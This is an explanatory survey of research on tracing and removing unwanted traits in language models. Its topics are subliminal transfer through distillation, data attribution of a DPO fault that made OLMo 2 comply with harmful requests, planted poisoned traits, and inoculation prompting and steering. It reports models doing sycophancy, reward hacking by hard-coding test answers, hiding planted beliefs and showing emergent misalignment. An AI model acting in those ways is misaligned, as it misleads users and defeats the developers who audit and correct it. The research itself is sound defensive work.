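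Using a different model as the teacher gives less protection when the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's probabilities, as in Muse Glimmer 30B's distillation. Tang and colleagues removed animal words from the prompts and the student's text, but the animal preference still transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs of the same model did not consistently transfer it more. Much of the signal was in the probabilities the teacher gave to animal words that were not in the text. Excluding those words from the loss reduced transfer sharply but did not always eliminate it.

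### What a content filter can guarantee

A content filter can guarantee, up to its measured recall, that certain material is absent from the training data. If a skill depends on facts found only in that material, the model will lack the skill until someone supplies the facts through fine-tuning or a prompt. But when the data was written by another model, the model being trained can pick up the first model's preferences and habits from text that doesn't refer to them, so a content filter can't guarantee that they are removed.

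It is not always clear which case applies. In phantom transfer, a related experiment, the teacher answers ordinary questions while following an instruction to favour something, such as the United Kingdom. A language model that knows the target then removes every answer that hints at it. A student trained on the remaining answers still picks up the preference, even if it comes from a different model family. Later work found that these answers contained faint traces of the preference, which people and language models could often identify, so a better filter might have stopped at least part of the transfer. Nobody has found comparable traces in the number lists.

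Filtering can also introduce a preference. In an experiment that Feng and colleagues repeated, researchers took an existing preference dataset and kept only the pairs whose preferred response became relatively more likely when they told a model to love owls. A student trained on those pairs began to mention owls. The preference came entirely from the choice of pairs, because no biased model had written any of the text. Developers who use a language model to select training data, or to remove preference pairs that would teach an unwanted trait, should check that model for biases.

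Developers can reduce the risk by recording which model wrote or selected each dataset and by avoiding a teacher built on the student's own base model. In Tang and colleagues' results, transfer through text was usually much weaker when the teacher had a different base model. Developers can also test the student with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, and look for the topic in stories and everyday answers too. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but still mentioned the target animal elsewhere.

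An auditor who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can also look for the trait in the difference between them. Amjith and colleagues translated this difference into the words whose probability it raises. The method did not require the training data, and it identified the trait of nearly every student they had trained on numbers, including colours and art styles that never appeared in the generated images.

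## How is an unwanted behaviour traced to the data or stage that caused it?

Comparing checkpoints from the whole pipeline, not just from before and after fine-tuning, helps an auditor find where a fault came from. The auditor usually identifies the stage first, then looks for the cause in that stage's data, and then reruns training without the suspected data.

### Finding the stage where a fault appears

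The developer runs the same test on every saved checkpoint to find where the result changes. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies this to twelve 7B checkpoints of Olmo 3. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. SFT for the Instruct model cut that rate to 3.0%, DPO raised it, and the final RL checkpoint scored 3.9%. The Think model's rate was 8.9% after SFT, also rose at DPO, and ended at 7.6%. Comparing only the base and final models would show a large improvement but miss the increases at DPO.

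A training stage combines a method with a dataset, so identifying the stage that introduced a behaviour does not show which of the two caused it. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traces a bias towards harmless options in the 32B Olmo models. In Olmo 3.1 Instruct, the bias stayed flat from the base model through SFT and jumped at DPO. Olmo 3 Think also went through DPO, but its bias stayed near the base model's level throughout. The Instruct preference pairs compare chat answers, while the Think pairs compare a strong model's reasoning with a weak one's. The most likely source is therefore the chat comparisons rather than DPO itself. But the two DPO runs also started from different SFT checkpoints, which could explain the difference, and only rerunning DPO with the datasets swapped would rule that out.

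### Tendencies that earlier training left behind

A stage can also bring out a difference that earlier training created but no test had detected. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint trained on 49 billion tokens and pretrained it on another 500 million. One version trained on ordinary web text, and another on descriptions of harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. Both then went through identical SFT and DPO, with three random seeds.

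After SFT, the two versions scored within about a point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general capability. DPO then lowered the web version's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety version's by 24.0. DPO triggered the loss, but its size depended on text the model was trained on before SFT, so a checkpoint comparison would wrongly attribute the whole loss to DPO. The 8.2-point difference is an interaction between the pretraining data and DPO. RL on an arithmetic task had a similar effect. Both versions learned the task equally well, but the web version's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety version's by 6.1.

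The protection largely disappeared when Lu and colleagues put the safety text before another 500 million tokens of web text instead of after it. The protection also shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when the same amount of safety text came after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining instead of 49 billion. A large model would therefore need far more late data to show the effect. Mid-training could supply enough, since it made up a little under 2% of Olmo 3's training tokens, and late data made up only 1% in the experiment where the protection was strongest.

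The stage at which a behaviour seems to appear also depends on what the test measures. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open models. In each trial they wrote a moral verdict into the conversation as the model's own answer and had the user disagree. They then measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict than it did after a neutral reply. For Olmo 3 7B, this excess rose from 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage to 59 points after 2,000 steps of mid-training, which had introduced instruction data. Post-training then lowered it in Instruct and raised it in Think, by roughly 15 points or less. By this measure, most of the model's sycophancy dates from mid-training. The study that found sycophantic agreement more than doubling at Olmo 3's DPO stage used a different test.

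Which questions a model gives in to pressure on is determined later in training. Huang and Cai found that a base model's pattern of giving in did little to predict the released model's, while the DPO checkpoint's pattern predicted most of it. For Tülu 3 8B, using the DPO checkpoint as a predictor removed 85% of the prediction error that remained after they accounted for behaviour without pressure. Using a model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%. Two models can therefore share a base and an average level of sycophancy but fail on different questions.

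### Ranking the training examples

Once the developer suspects a stage, they can use data attribution to estimate which of that stage's training examples caused the behaviour. The most direct method is to train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a formula that predicts the behaviour from the examples each model was trained on. This can take thousands of models, so researchers mostly use retraining to check faster methods. They use the faster method to predict how the behaviour will differ between subsets, retrain on each subset, and calculate the correlation between the predictions and the results.

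Chance differences between training runs make even a good method look poor in this check. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the effect. If $\rho$ is the true correlation, $\lambda$ is the variance from random seeds divided by the variance from the choice of subset, and each subset gets $R$ training runs, the measured correlation is

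$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

For a small image classifier, $\lambda$ was typically 3.43, so a perfect method would score only 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, $\lambda$ was 0.39, so a perfect method would score 0.85 with one run per subset. Vary and colleagues show how to estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it.

Gradient methods avoid most of the retraining. Let $f(\theta)$ measure the behaviour of a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $L(z,\theta)$ be the training loss on example $z$. One training step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$, so it changes the behaviour by about $-\eta\,\nabla f^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta)$. Examples for which this number is large and positive push the model towards the behaviour. Influence functions instead estimate what would happen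 if $z$ had slightly more weight throughout training:

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which accounts for how much the change would raise the loss on the other examples. For a language model, $H$ is far too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it. LESS, a widely used method, omits $H$ and directly compares gradients that have been adjusted for the optimiser and compressed.

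Activation methods compare activations, the numbers a model's layers compute as it processes text. They rely on the observation that many behaviours correspond roughly to directions in activation space. The choice of method matters, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever one supports the claim they want to make.

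### A fault in OLMo 2's preference data

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used an activation-based method to trace a fault in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests that the SFT checkpoint refused, but only under a condition that standard safety tests leave out.

Their method starts with a prompt $p$ that the two checkpoints answer differently. Let $r_0$ be the SFT checkpoint's response and $r_1$ the DPO checkpoint's. They feed both responses to the SFT checkpoint and average its activations at one layer over the tokens of each response, which gives $\bar a(p,r_0)$ and $\bar a(p,r_1)$. The difference is the behaviour-change vector. They do the same for the preferred response $r_d^+$ and the rejected response $r_d^-$ in each preference pair $d$, which gives that pair's datapoint vector:

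$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(p,r_1) - \bar a(p,r_0), \qquad v_d = \bar a(p_d,r_d^+) - \bar a(p_d,r_d^-)$$

The score of a pair is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is close to 1 if the pair pushes the model toward the fault, close to 0 if the pair is unrelated to it, and negative if the pair pushes the model away from it. Computing datapoint vectors requires only the SFT checkpoint, so a developer could also use them to inspect preference data before training.

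Xiao and Aranguri did not know about the fault in advance. They computed the scores for a random sample of real user prompts and preference pairs, and grouped those with similar scores. One group involved heavier use of bold type, another involved longer replies to greetings, and a third involved harmful requests that only the DPO checkpoint answered. They wrote 150 prompts that triggered this last fault and averaged their behaviour-change vectors. Adding twice this average to the SFT checkpoint's activations raised its compliance rate from almost zero to 29%, so the vector represented the fault.

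They then ranked all 378,341 preference pairs. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. These pairs entered the dataset unintentionally. The Allen Institute had sampled responses from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them, and GPT-4o sometimes gave the compliant response a higher grade.

To test the ranking, Xiao and Aranguri changed the top-ranked pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They either removed the pairs or switched their labels, so that the model learned to prefer the refusal. For comparison, they also picked pairs at random, with LESS, and with a language-model judge that rated how much more toxic the preferred response was than the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on 120 test prompts, with 100 responses to each. For the original DPO model, 7.63%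 of responses were harmful.

| Change | Pairs chosen by | 3,000 pairs | 12,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Random choice | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 |
| Removed | LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 |
| Removed | Activation vectors | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 |
| Removed | Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 |
| Switched | Random choice | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Switched | LESS | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
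| Switched | Activation vectors | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Switched | Language-model judge | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs chosen by the activation method, about 8% of the data, cut the fault by 63%, while switching them cut it by 78%. Removal left mathematics and instruction-following scores roughly unchanged. Switching lowered the GSM8K score from 72.5 to 68.2 and raised the share of safe requests that the model refused from 6.8% to 11.2%.

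Ranking the whole dataset with activation vectors took 12 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and cost about $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost $320, and the judge cost $500. These figures exclude retraining.

The activation method's advantage over the judge is clearer in cost than in accuracy. It led by 0.75 points when 30,000 pairs were removed, but the judge did better when 3,000 were removed. Removing 12,000 random pairs gave a rate of 8.18% and removing 30,000 gave 6.67%. That gap of 1.5 points, twice the activation method's lead, probably reflects chance differences between training runs. The published error margins, of about half a point or less, cover only the choice of test prompts.

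### When removal identifies the cause

The removal test shows that the chosen pairs contributed to the fault, because removing them lowered its rate far more than removing random sets of the same size, with the rest of the training unchanged. The rate was still 2.86%, compared with almost zero after SFT, so the remaining pairs or some broader effect of DPO also contributed.

Removing random pairs is a weak control, though, because few of them involve harmful requests. A stricter control would remove an equal number of other pairs about harmful requests, and this might also reduce the fault. The judge selected pairs only for toxic preferred responses, regardless of the condition that triggers the fault, yet removing those pairs worked nearly as well. The cause may therefore be the whole class of pairs that reward harmful compliance, rather than specifically those most similar to the fault.

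Different data can also have the same effect. Xiao and Aranguri identified which of the 20 source models had written an unusually large share of the top-ranked preferred responses, then removed every pair that contained a response from the top four. With the activation ranking, the top four were two InternLM and two Gemma models, and removing their pairs cut the harmful rate to 2.33%. The judge's ranking produced four different models, and removing theirs cut the rate to 3.03%. A developer who saw only one of these results could have blamed those four models. The best result, 1.17%, came from a variant that scored each pair by its closest match to any of the 150 vectors. But these removals were large. The InternLM and Gemma models had written the preferred response in 99,000 pairs, over a quarter of the dataset, and there was no random removal of that size for comparison.

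Overlap like this can also hide a cause. If 5,000 pairs teach a fault and any 1,000 are enough to produce it, removing the top 3,000 leaves the fault in place, even though the removed pairs were teaching it too. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) found a similar problem in how models learn grammar. Sentences that directly contain a grammatical pattern made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for that pattern. A fault that remains after data are removed is therefore weak evidence that those data were harmless. Removal works better for narrow facts that few examples contain. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark with planted false facts, removing the ten top-ranked examples for each entity and retraining made the false answers less common.

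Switching labels gives weaker evidence about the original cause, because it also teaches the model something new. Switching 30,000 randomly chosen pairs still cut the harmful rate by about a third, to 4.96%. It also lowered the GSM8K score to 68.5 and raised refusals of safe requests to 10.8%. Targeted switching had almost the same side effects. All three results from random switching moved towards those of the SFT checkpoint, so switching labels probably weakens DPO as a whole.

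*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared deleting or reweighting SFT examples with rewriting them. It used influence functions to find the examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, then changed 2.5% of the SFT data. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples changed the behaviour strongly in either direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did. A developer who wants a repair may therefore prefer to rewrite or switch data, but a successful repair doesn't prove that the original examples caused the fault.

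The OLMo 2 case lacks the reverse of the removal test. In that test, the developer would add the top-ranked pairs to a dataset that does not produce the fault and check whether the fault appears. If it did, the pairs would be sufficient to cause it in that pipeline, though other pairs might be too.

Attribution is less reliable in RL, where the model generates its own training data. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B during GRPO training and tested whether gradient methods could find the training steps responsible. Ranking steps by gradient size alone, ignoring the behaviour, found them at more than four times the chance rate. This ranking matched or beat the best method that targeted the behaviour on two of three seeds. A method can therefore seem to locate a cause when it has only found the steps with the largest gradients.

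### Comparing outputs when the data are missing

Someone who has two checkpoints but no training data can still work out some of what the model learned between them. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this by comparing the models' logits, the raw scores that a model gives every possible next token before it converts them to probabilities. For a text $x$ and a token $v$, they calculate

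$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{after}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

The recommended setup uses the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each position, the method picks the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then lists the tokens picked most often across all positions. A model that has learned about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher score even in the middle of an unrelated news story. An optional step groups tokens whose scores tend to rise in the same contexts. This step produced separate groups for baking and computer code when the model had been trained on false facts about both.

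Kocher and colleagues tested the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and to hide them. One pass over web text produced words related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matched the belief that reward models favour recipes containing it. The method also produced "cat" and "kitten" for a model that had acquired a love of cats from training on number sequences.

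The list gives topics but not what the model learned about them. For example, "chocolate" doesn't show whether the model expects reward models to like or dislike it. The researchers already knew the 52 beliefs and could compare the words with them. The results also depend on the texts used. Mathematics problems produced words about odds, and multilingual text produced words about colours. Both models must have the same tokenizer. The auditor also needs the scores for the full vocabulary, which an ordinary chat service doesn't provide.

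### A planted preference that survived later training

The auditor also has to choose the right pair of checkpoints, because a fault in the released model may have been introduced several stages earlier. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) used number sequences to plant a preference for owls in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then ran 100 steps of GRPO on school mathematics problems, with nothing about animals in the data or the reward. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 68.5% to 78.5%, while the share of answers naming the owl, over 50 questions about favourite animals, fell only from 94% to 92%.

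An auditor who compared only the checkpoints before and after this RL would see better mathematics and almost no change in the preference. Comparing the final model with the original one can still reveal the preference. Talaei and colleagues added a very small set of parameters to the original model and trained them to imitate the final one. Because so few parameters can't copy every difference, they mostly captured the strongest consistent one, which made the preference much more obvious. An automated auditor that didn't know the topic then identified the preference in 28 of 30 sessions.

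The result covers one preference and a short RL run, and Talaei and colleagues note that a later stage could remove such a preference. Lu and colleagues' arithmetic RL, which also had no connection to safety, did reduce their models' tendency to refuse. Developers therefore can't assume that unrelated training will either preserve a trait or remove it.

### Who can run these tests

| What the investigator has | What they can do |
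|---|---|
| The released model | Test for the fault |
| Checkpoints from several stages | Find the stage where it appears and compare outputs |
| Checkpoints and training data | Rank the examples |
| Checkpoints, data, training code and enough compute | Retrain and test the ranking |

Developers can do all of this with their own models, but outsiders rarely can. OpenAI has searched its training for the source of its models' habit of mentioning goblins. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of how chatbots give advice, could not isolate what each training stage contributed to commercial models because their developers don't release intermediate checkpoints, so it used OLMo 2 and other open models. Xiao and Aranguri also chose OLMo 2, because they knew of no other recent, competitive model family with public post-training data, code and checkpoints.

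Even when everything is public, computing power limits which causes an outsider can test. The table of removals and switches for OLMo 2 required 24 DPO runs, so Xiao and Aranguri studied only one fault in depth. Tracing a fault to pretraining data the same way would require rerunning the whole pipeline.

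## How can one lesson be kept out of a fine-tuning stage?

A developer who has traced a fault to one stage can remove it by rerunning that stage from the preceding checkpoint with a changed training signal. The developer can also correct the finished model with further training or a standing instruction.

### Rerunning the stage or correcting the finished model

An instruction requires no training, so OpenAI could use one as a stopgap for its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Corrective training takes some compute but often needs only a few thousand examples. A rerun usually needs much more, and the amount depends on the stage. When Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, the public post-training data for Olmo 3, SFT took two passes over 2.15 million examples and DPO took one pass over about 260,000 preference pairs. Redoing SFT would also mean redoing DPO.

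Corrections are less reliable than they look in standard tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. This causes emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. After further training on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, as in a coding task, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. The original GPT-4o scored zero on the same test.

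An instruction at deployment can have even less effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on data that taught it to agree with users about arithmetic, then told it at test time that the user might be wrong. The best of seven such instructions reduced the sycophancy only slightly.

A rerun is not always better, though. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations. The model passed the standard test but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt, far more often than the model that received corrective training afterwards. A rerun helps only if the model no longer learns the fault from the new signal, so the developer has to know what the model will learn from the data.

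### What a preference dataset will teach

Bhalla and colleagues look for this before any training. They run the preferred and rejected responses through the SFT model and use a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into about 65,000 features. They then group features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters, each meant to represent a concept such as refusal or religious text.

For preference pair $i$ and cluster $m$, they compute a score $u_{i,m}$. Each feature in the cluster counts +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the preferred response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over the cluster. They also sort the pairs into 512 topic groups, and for each group $B_k$ they calculate

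$$\Delta_{k,m} = \operatorname{mean}_{i \in B_k}(u_{i,m}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \notin B_k}(u_{i,m})$$

A large positive value means annotators favoured the concept more on this topic than elsewhere. Subtracting the average outside the group matters because preferred responses may be longer in general, which makes many features more common in them. The topic groups depend only on which concepts appear in either response, not on which one annotators preferred, so the grouping doesn't build in the preference the test is meant to detect.

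A second version of the method starts from the prompts and identifies how the preferred responses differ on each kind of prompt. It can find narrower patterns, often in only about 0.1% of the data. To check both versions, the team trained with DPO and compared the predicted changes with the actual ones. The predictions explained 90% of the variation between clusters in the first version and 58% in the second. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the figures may be lower for other kinds of prompt.

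The search found pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, the same kind of fault that Xiao and Aranguri traced in OLMo 2. It also found pairs that reward questionable fan fiction, knowledge of benchmark questions, sycophantic answers about speculative physics, and extra hyperlinks (almost always invented) on sensitive topics.

### A reward as a sum of concept scores

To explain how a developer could block one of these lessons, Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a combination of concepts. Let $c_i(x,y)$ be a positive score from a classifier that rises when response $y$ shows concept $i$, and suppose that the reward is the sum of the logarithms of these scores. Substituting this into the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty gives

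$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y)\Big) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\prod_i c_i(x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

Each concept multiplies the probability of a response by its own factor. If $u$ is the unwanted concept, subtracting $\log c_u$ from the reward removes the factor $c_u^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the other factors unchanged.

Removing one factor leaves the other factors unchanged, but it may still change the other behaviours. Those stay the same only if the concepts are statistically independent, meaning that a response with one concept is no more or less likely to have another. In an invented example, half of the reference model's answers are flattering and half are warm. The reward multiplies the weight of flattering answers by 4 and of warm answers by 2, and the developer removes the factor for flattery. In the correlated version,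 40% of the reference answers have both traits, 40% have neither, and 10% have each trait alone.

| Traits in the reference model | Reward | Flattering answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Both factors | 80% | 67% |
| Independent | Flattery factor removed | 50% | 67% |
| Correlated | Both factors | 86% | 81% |
| Correlated | Flattery factor removed | 60% | 67% |

If the traits are independent, flattery returns to its original 50% and warmth is unaffected. If they are correlated, the model loses some of its warmth, and flattery stays above 50% because the reward for warmth still favours answers that happen to flatter. The same kind of correlation can cause a fix for one reward bias to introduce another.

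### Four ways to remove the same term

Data filtering removes the preference pairs in which the unwanted concept explains why one response won. For example, if bold type no longer predicts which response won, the remaining pairs don't reward it. The developer can drop whole pairs or only the words that carry the concept, as in token-level filtering of pretraining data.

Reward shaping subtracts the concept's score directly:

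$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_u(x,y)$$

Here $s_u$ is an estimate of $\log c_u$, taken from a sparse autoencoder feature or from a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

Activation steering and inoculation prompting leave the reward alone and instead make the model show the unwanted concept during training. Steering adds a multiple of the concept's direction to the model's activations. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the concept to the training prompt. The developer drops the steering or the request once training is over. Both increase the log-probability of a response by some amount

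$$A_u(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, u\text{ supplied}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

which is large for responses that show the concept. To reproduce training responses with distribution $q$, the policy has to make up the difference between $\log q(y \mid x)$ and $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Supplying the concept reduces this difference by $A_u$. If a flattering answer is four times as common in the data as in the model's own writing, training has to quadruple its probability. If a request for flattery has already quadrupled it, there is nothing left to learn from that answer.

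The same idea works in DPO. DPO trains on the margin $\Delta_\theta$, which is how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Bhalla and colleagues add an offset to its loss:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\Delta_\theta + \lambda\,(A_u(x,y_w) - A_u(x,y_l))\big)\big]$$

At the start of training, $\Delta_\theta = 0$, so without an offset each pair updates the policy with a weight of 0.5. If the preferred response shows the unwanted concept and the offset is 2, the weight falls to $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$, less than a quarter of what it was. If the rejected response shows the concept, the offset is −2 and the weight rises to 0.88.

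This argument covers what the model has to learn while the steering or the request is present. It doesn't establish how the model will behave once that is removed, and the model could learn to show the trait only in contexts that resemble training.

### Five planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the methods on traits they had planted in Llama-3.1-8B: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding a position on contested questions, and working the word "goblin" into answers. For each trait, they rewrote about 5% of the SFT responses to show it. They also replaced about 5% of the DPO pairs with new ones in which the preferred response showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. The poisoned model mentioned goblins in half of its answers to benchmark questions.

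The team then repeated DPO with each method. Reward shaping, steering and inoculation prompting substantially reduced most of the traits. Token filtering was less reliable for the four broad traits, because removing a few words does not remove a formal or overconfident tone. It works better for the goblin habit, which is defined by specific words. The team did not test removing whole pairs, which here would simply have undone the poisoning.

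The conditions were favourable because the researchers knew each trait in advance and their classifiers detected it almost perfectly, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of at least 0.96.

### Results on the real preference data

Dolci's own faults were harder to remove. DPO on Dolci makes a model use more bold type, dashes, emojis, tables and horizontal rules. Bhalla and colleagues tried to remove these one at a time. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best and often returned the targeted formatting to the SFT model's rate with little loss of accuracy on general benchmarks. But most versions also reduced formatting the team had not targeted. For instance, a linear probe trained to find bold type also detected other kinds of heavy formatting. Sparse autoencoder features were more specific but removed less of the target, perhaps because the autoencoder had split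 bold type into several features and the team had missed some.

DPO on Dolci also made models comply with more harmful requests. On four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. With a larger $\lambda$, reward shaping can also push the model in the opposite direction from the lesson, whereas filtering can only remove what the data would have taught.

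Inoculation prompting had worked on the planted traits, but it did not consistently improve refusals, and the team dropped it from this comparison. Steering towards refusal on the preferred responses also did poorly. The same steering direction had less effect on the model after training, which suggests that the model had learned to bypass the intervention. Steering on the rejected responses, which include the refusals that the data discourage, worked better.

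Results were weakest for faults tied to particular kinds of prompt. The best method for each fault reduced physics sycophancy, questionable fan fiction, benchmark recognition and invented links on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. The SFT model was already sycophantic in general, and few DPO pairs outside physics showed clear sycophancy. Increasing $\lambda$ therefore reduced sycophancy only to about the SFT level, and very large values lowered benchmark accuracy. The fan fiction problem persisted even after filtering. The team found a larger group of similar examples in the SFT data, and rerunning only DPO can't remove what the model learned in SFT.

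### Asking for the fault during training

Two teams introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. The prompt also made GPT-4.1 learn to use capitals less well, though this did not happen with a smaller Qwen model.

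The content of the request matters. The team found that asking for a malicious assistant, or describing the subtle errors in the code, reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, while a similar prompt that didn't mention the errors did not. They also taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them.

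Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. Asking for such solutions during training made the model write more correct programs afterwards and cheat less. Two of the four requests left it better than before training, probably because it still learned syntax and how to follow instructions from the bad examples. In the other settings, and with another model, requests that brought out more of the unwanted behavior before training tended to work better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. Small changes in wording could still matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

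*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the method in production RL, where it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%. One risk is that the request makes the model try more of the unwanted strategies, which RL can then reinforce.

The main weakness is that the fault can return when a prompt resembles the training request. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When asked its name in that format, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Ten models were then trained with the request "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the request in the prompt, seven of them answered "Hitler" at most 1% of the time. With it, the rate was close to 100%. The rate was also substantial when the prompt gave the opposite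 instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

Training on the model's own responses, as RL does, may reduce the problem. In another test, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions. When the training request was present, it gave misaligned answers to other questions about 12% of the time if it had learned from its own responses and 22% if it had learned from another model's. One of the other two models tested did not improve when trained on its own responses.

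An auditor can search for such triggers by comparing activations. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the fault when the internal state it produces is closer to the one the training request produced. Similarity in wording was a weaker predictor.

Others have replaced the request with a new token that the model learns, so that ordinary text is less likely to trigger the fault. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that this helped against reward hacking but failed for toxic replies and sycophancy about arithmetic. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a token for "quarantine" during mid-training, but mentioning a sandbox in the prompt still raised the misalignment rate from 0.21 to 0.38, and mentioning a simulation raised it to 0.43.

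### Adding or removing a direction during training

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering in 2025. They start with a persona vector, the difference between a model's average activations on responses that show a trait and on responses that don't. Adding this vector during fine-tuning gives the model the trait temporarily, so the weights need to change less to fit the data. In early tests, the method preserved general knowledge, but whether the model still refused harmful requests was not measured.

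Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts), with and without preventative steering. Without steering, the models showed the trait at rates of 89% to 100%. In the table, attack success is the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench test that the model carried out.

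| Model | Trait | Trait rate with strongest steering | Attack success without steering | Attack success with strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
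| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. This side effect was welcome, perhaps because the hallucination data had weakened refusals and steering counteracted this. For sycophancy, the safety tests gave conflicting results about whether models had become more or less safe. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed these changes. Each result comes from a single run.

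Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, does the opposite of preventative steering. It removes the concept from the activations throughout training, so the model can't use it to fit the data. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the concept's directions, each activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h$$

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a roughly tenfold reduction in emergent misalignment on the two models that Casademunt and colleagues tested. It also notes that their method requires a separate sparse autoencoder for each new model and a person to interpret the features. It recommends stopping training early as a simpler alternative.

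The choice of directions to remove matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a set of directions linked to misaligned personas during fine-tuning, which prevented broad misalignment. Removing the same number of random directions left the misalignment rate at 27.5%. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised increases in chosen features during fine-tuning, but misalignment could re-emerge when training continued for longer.

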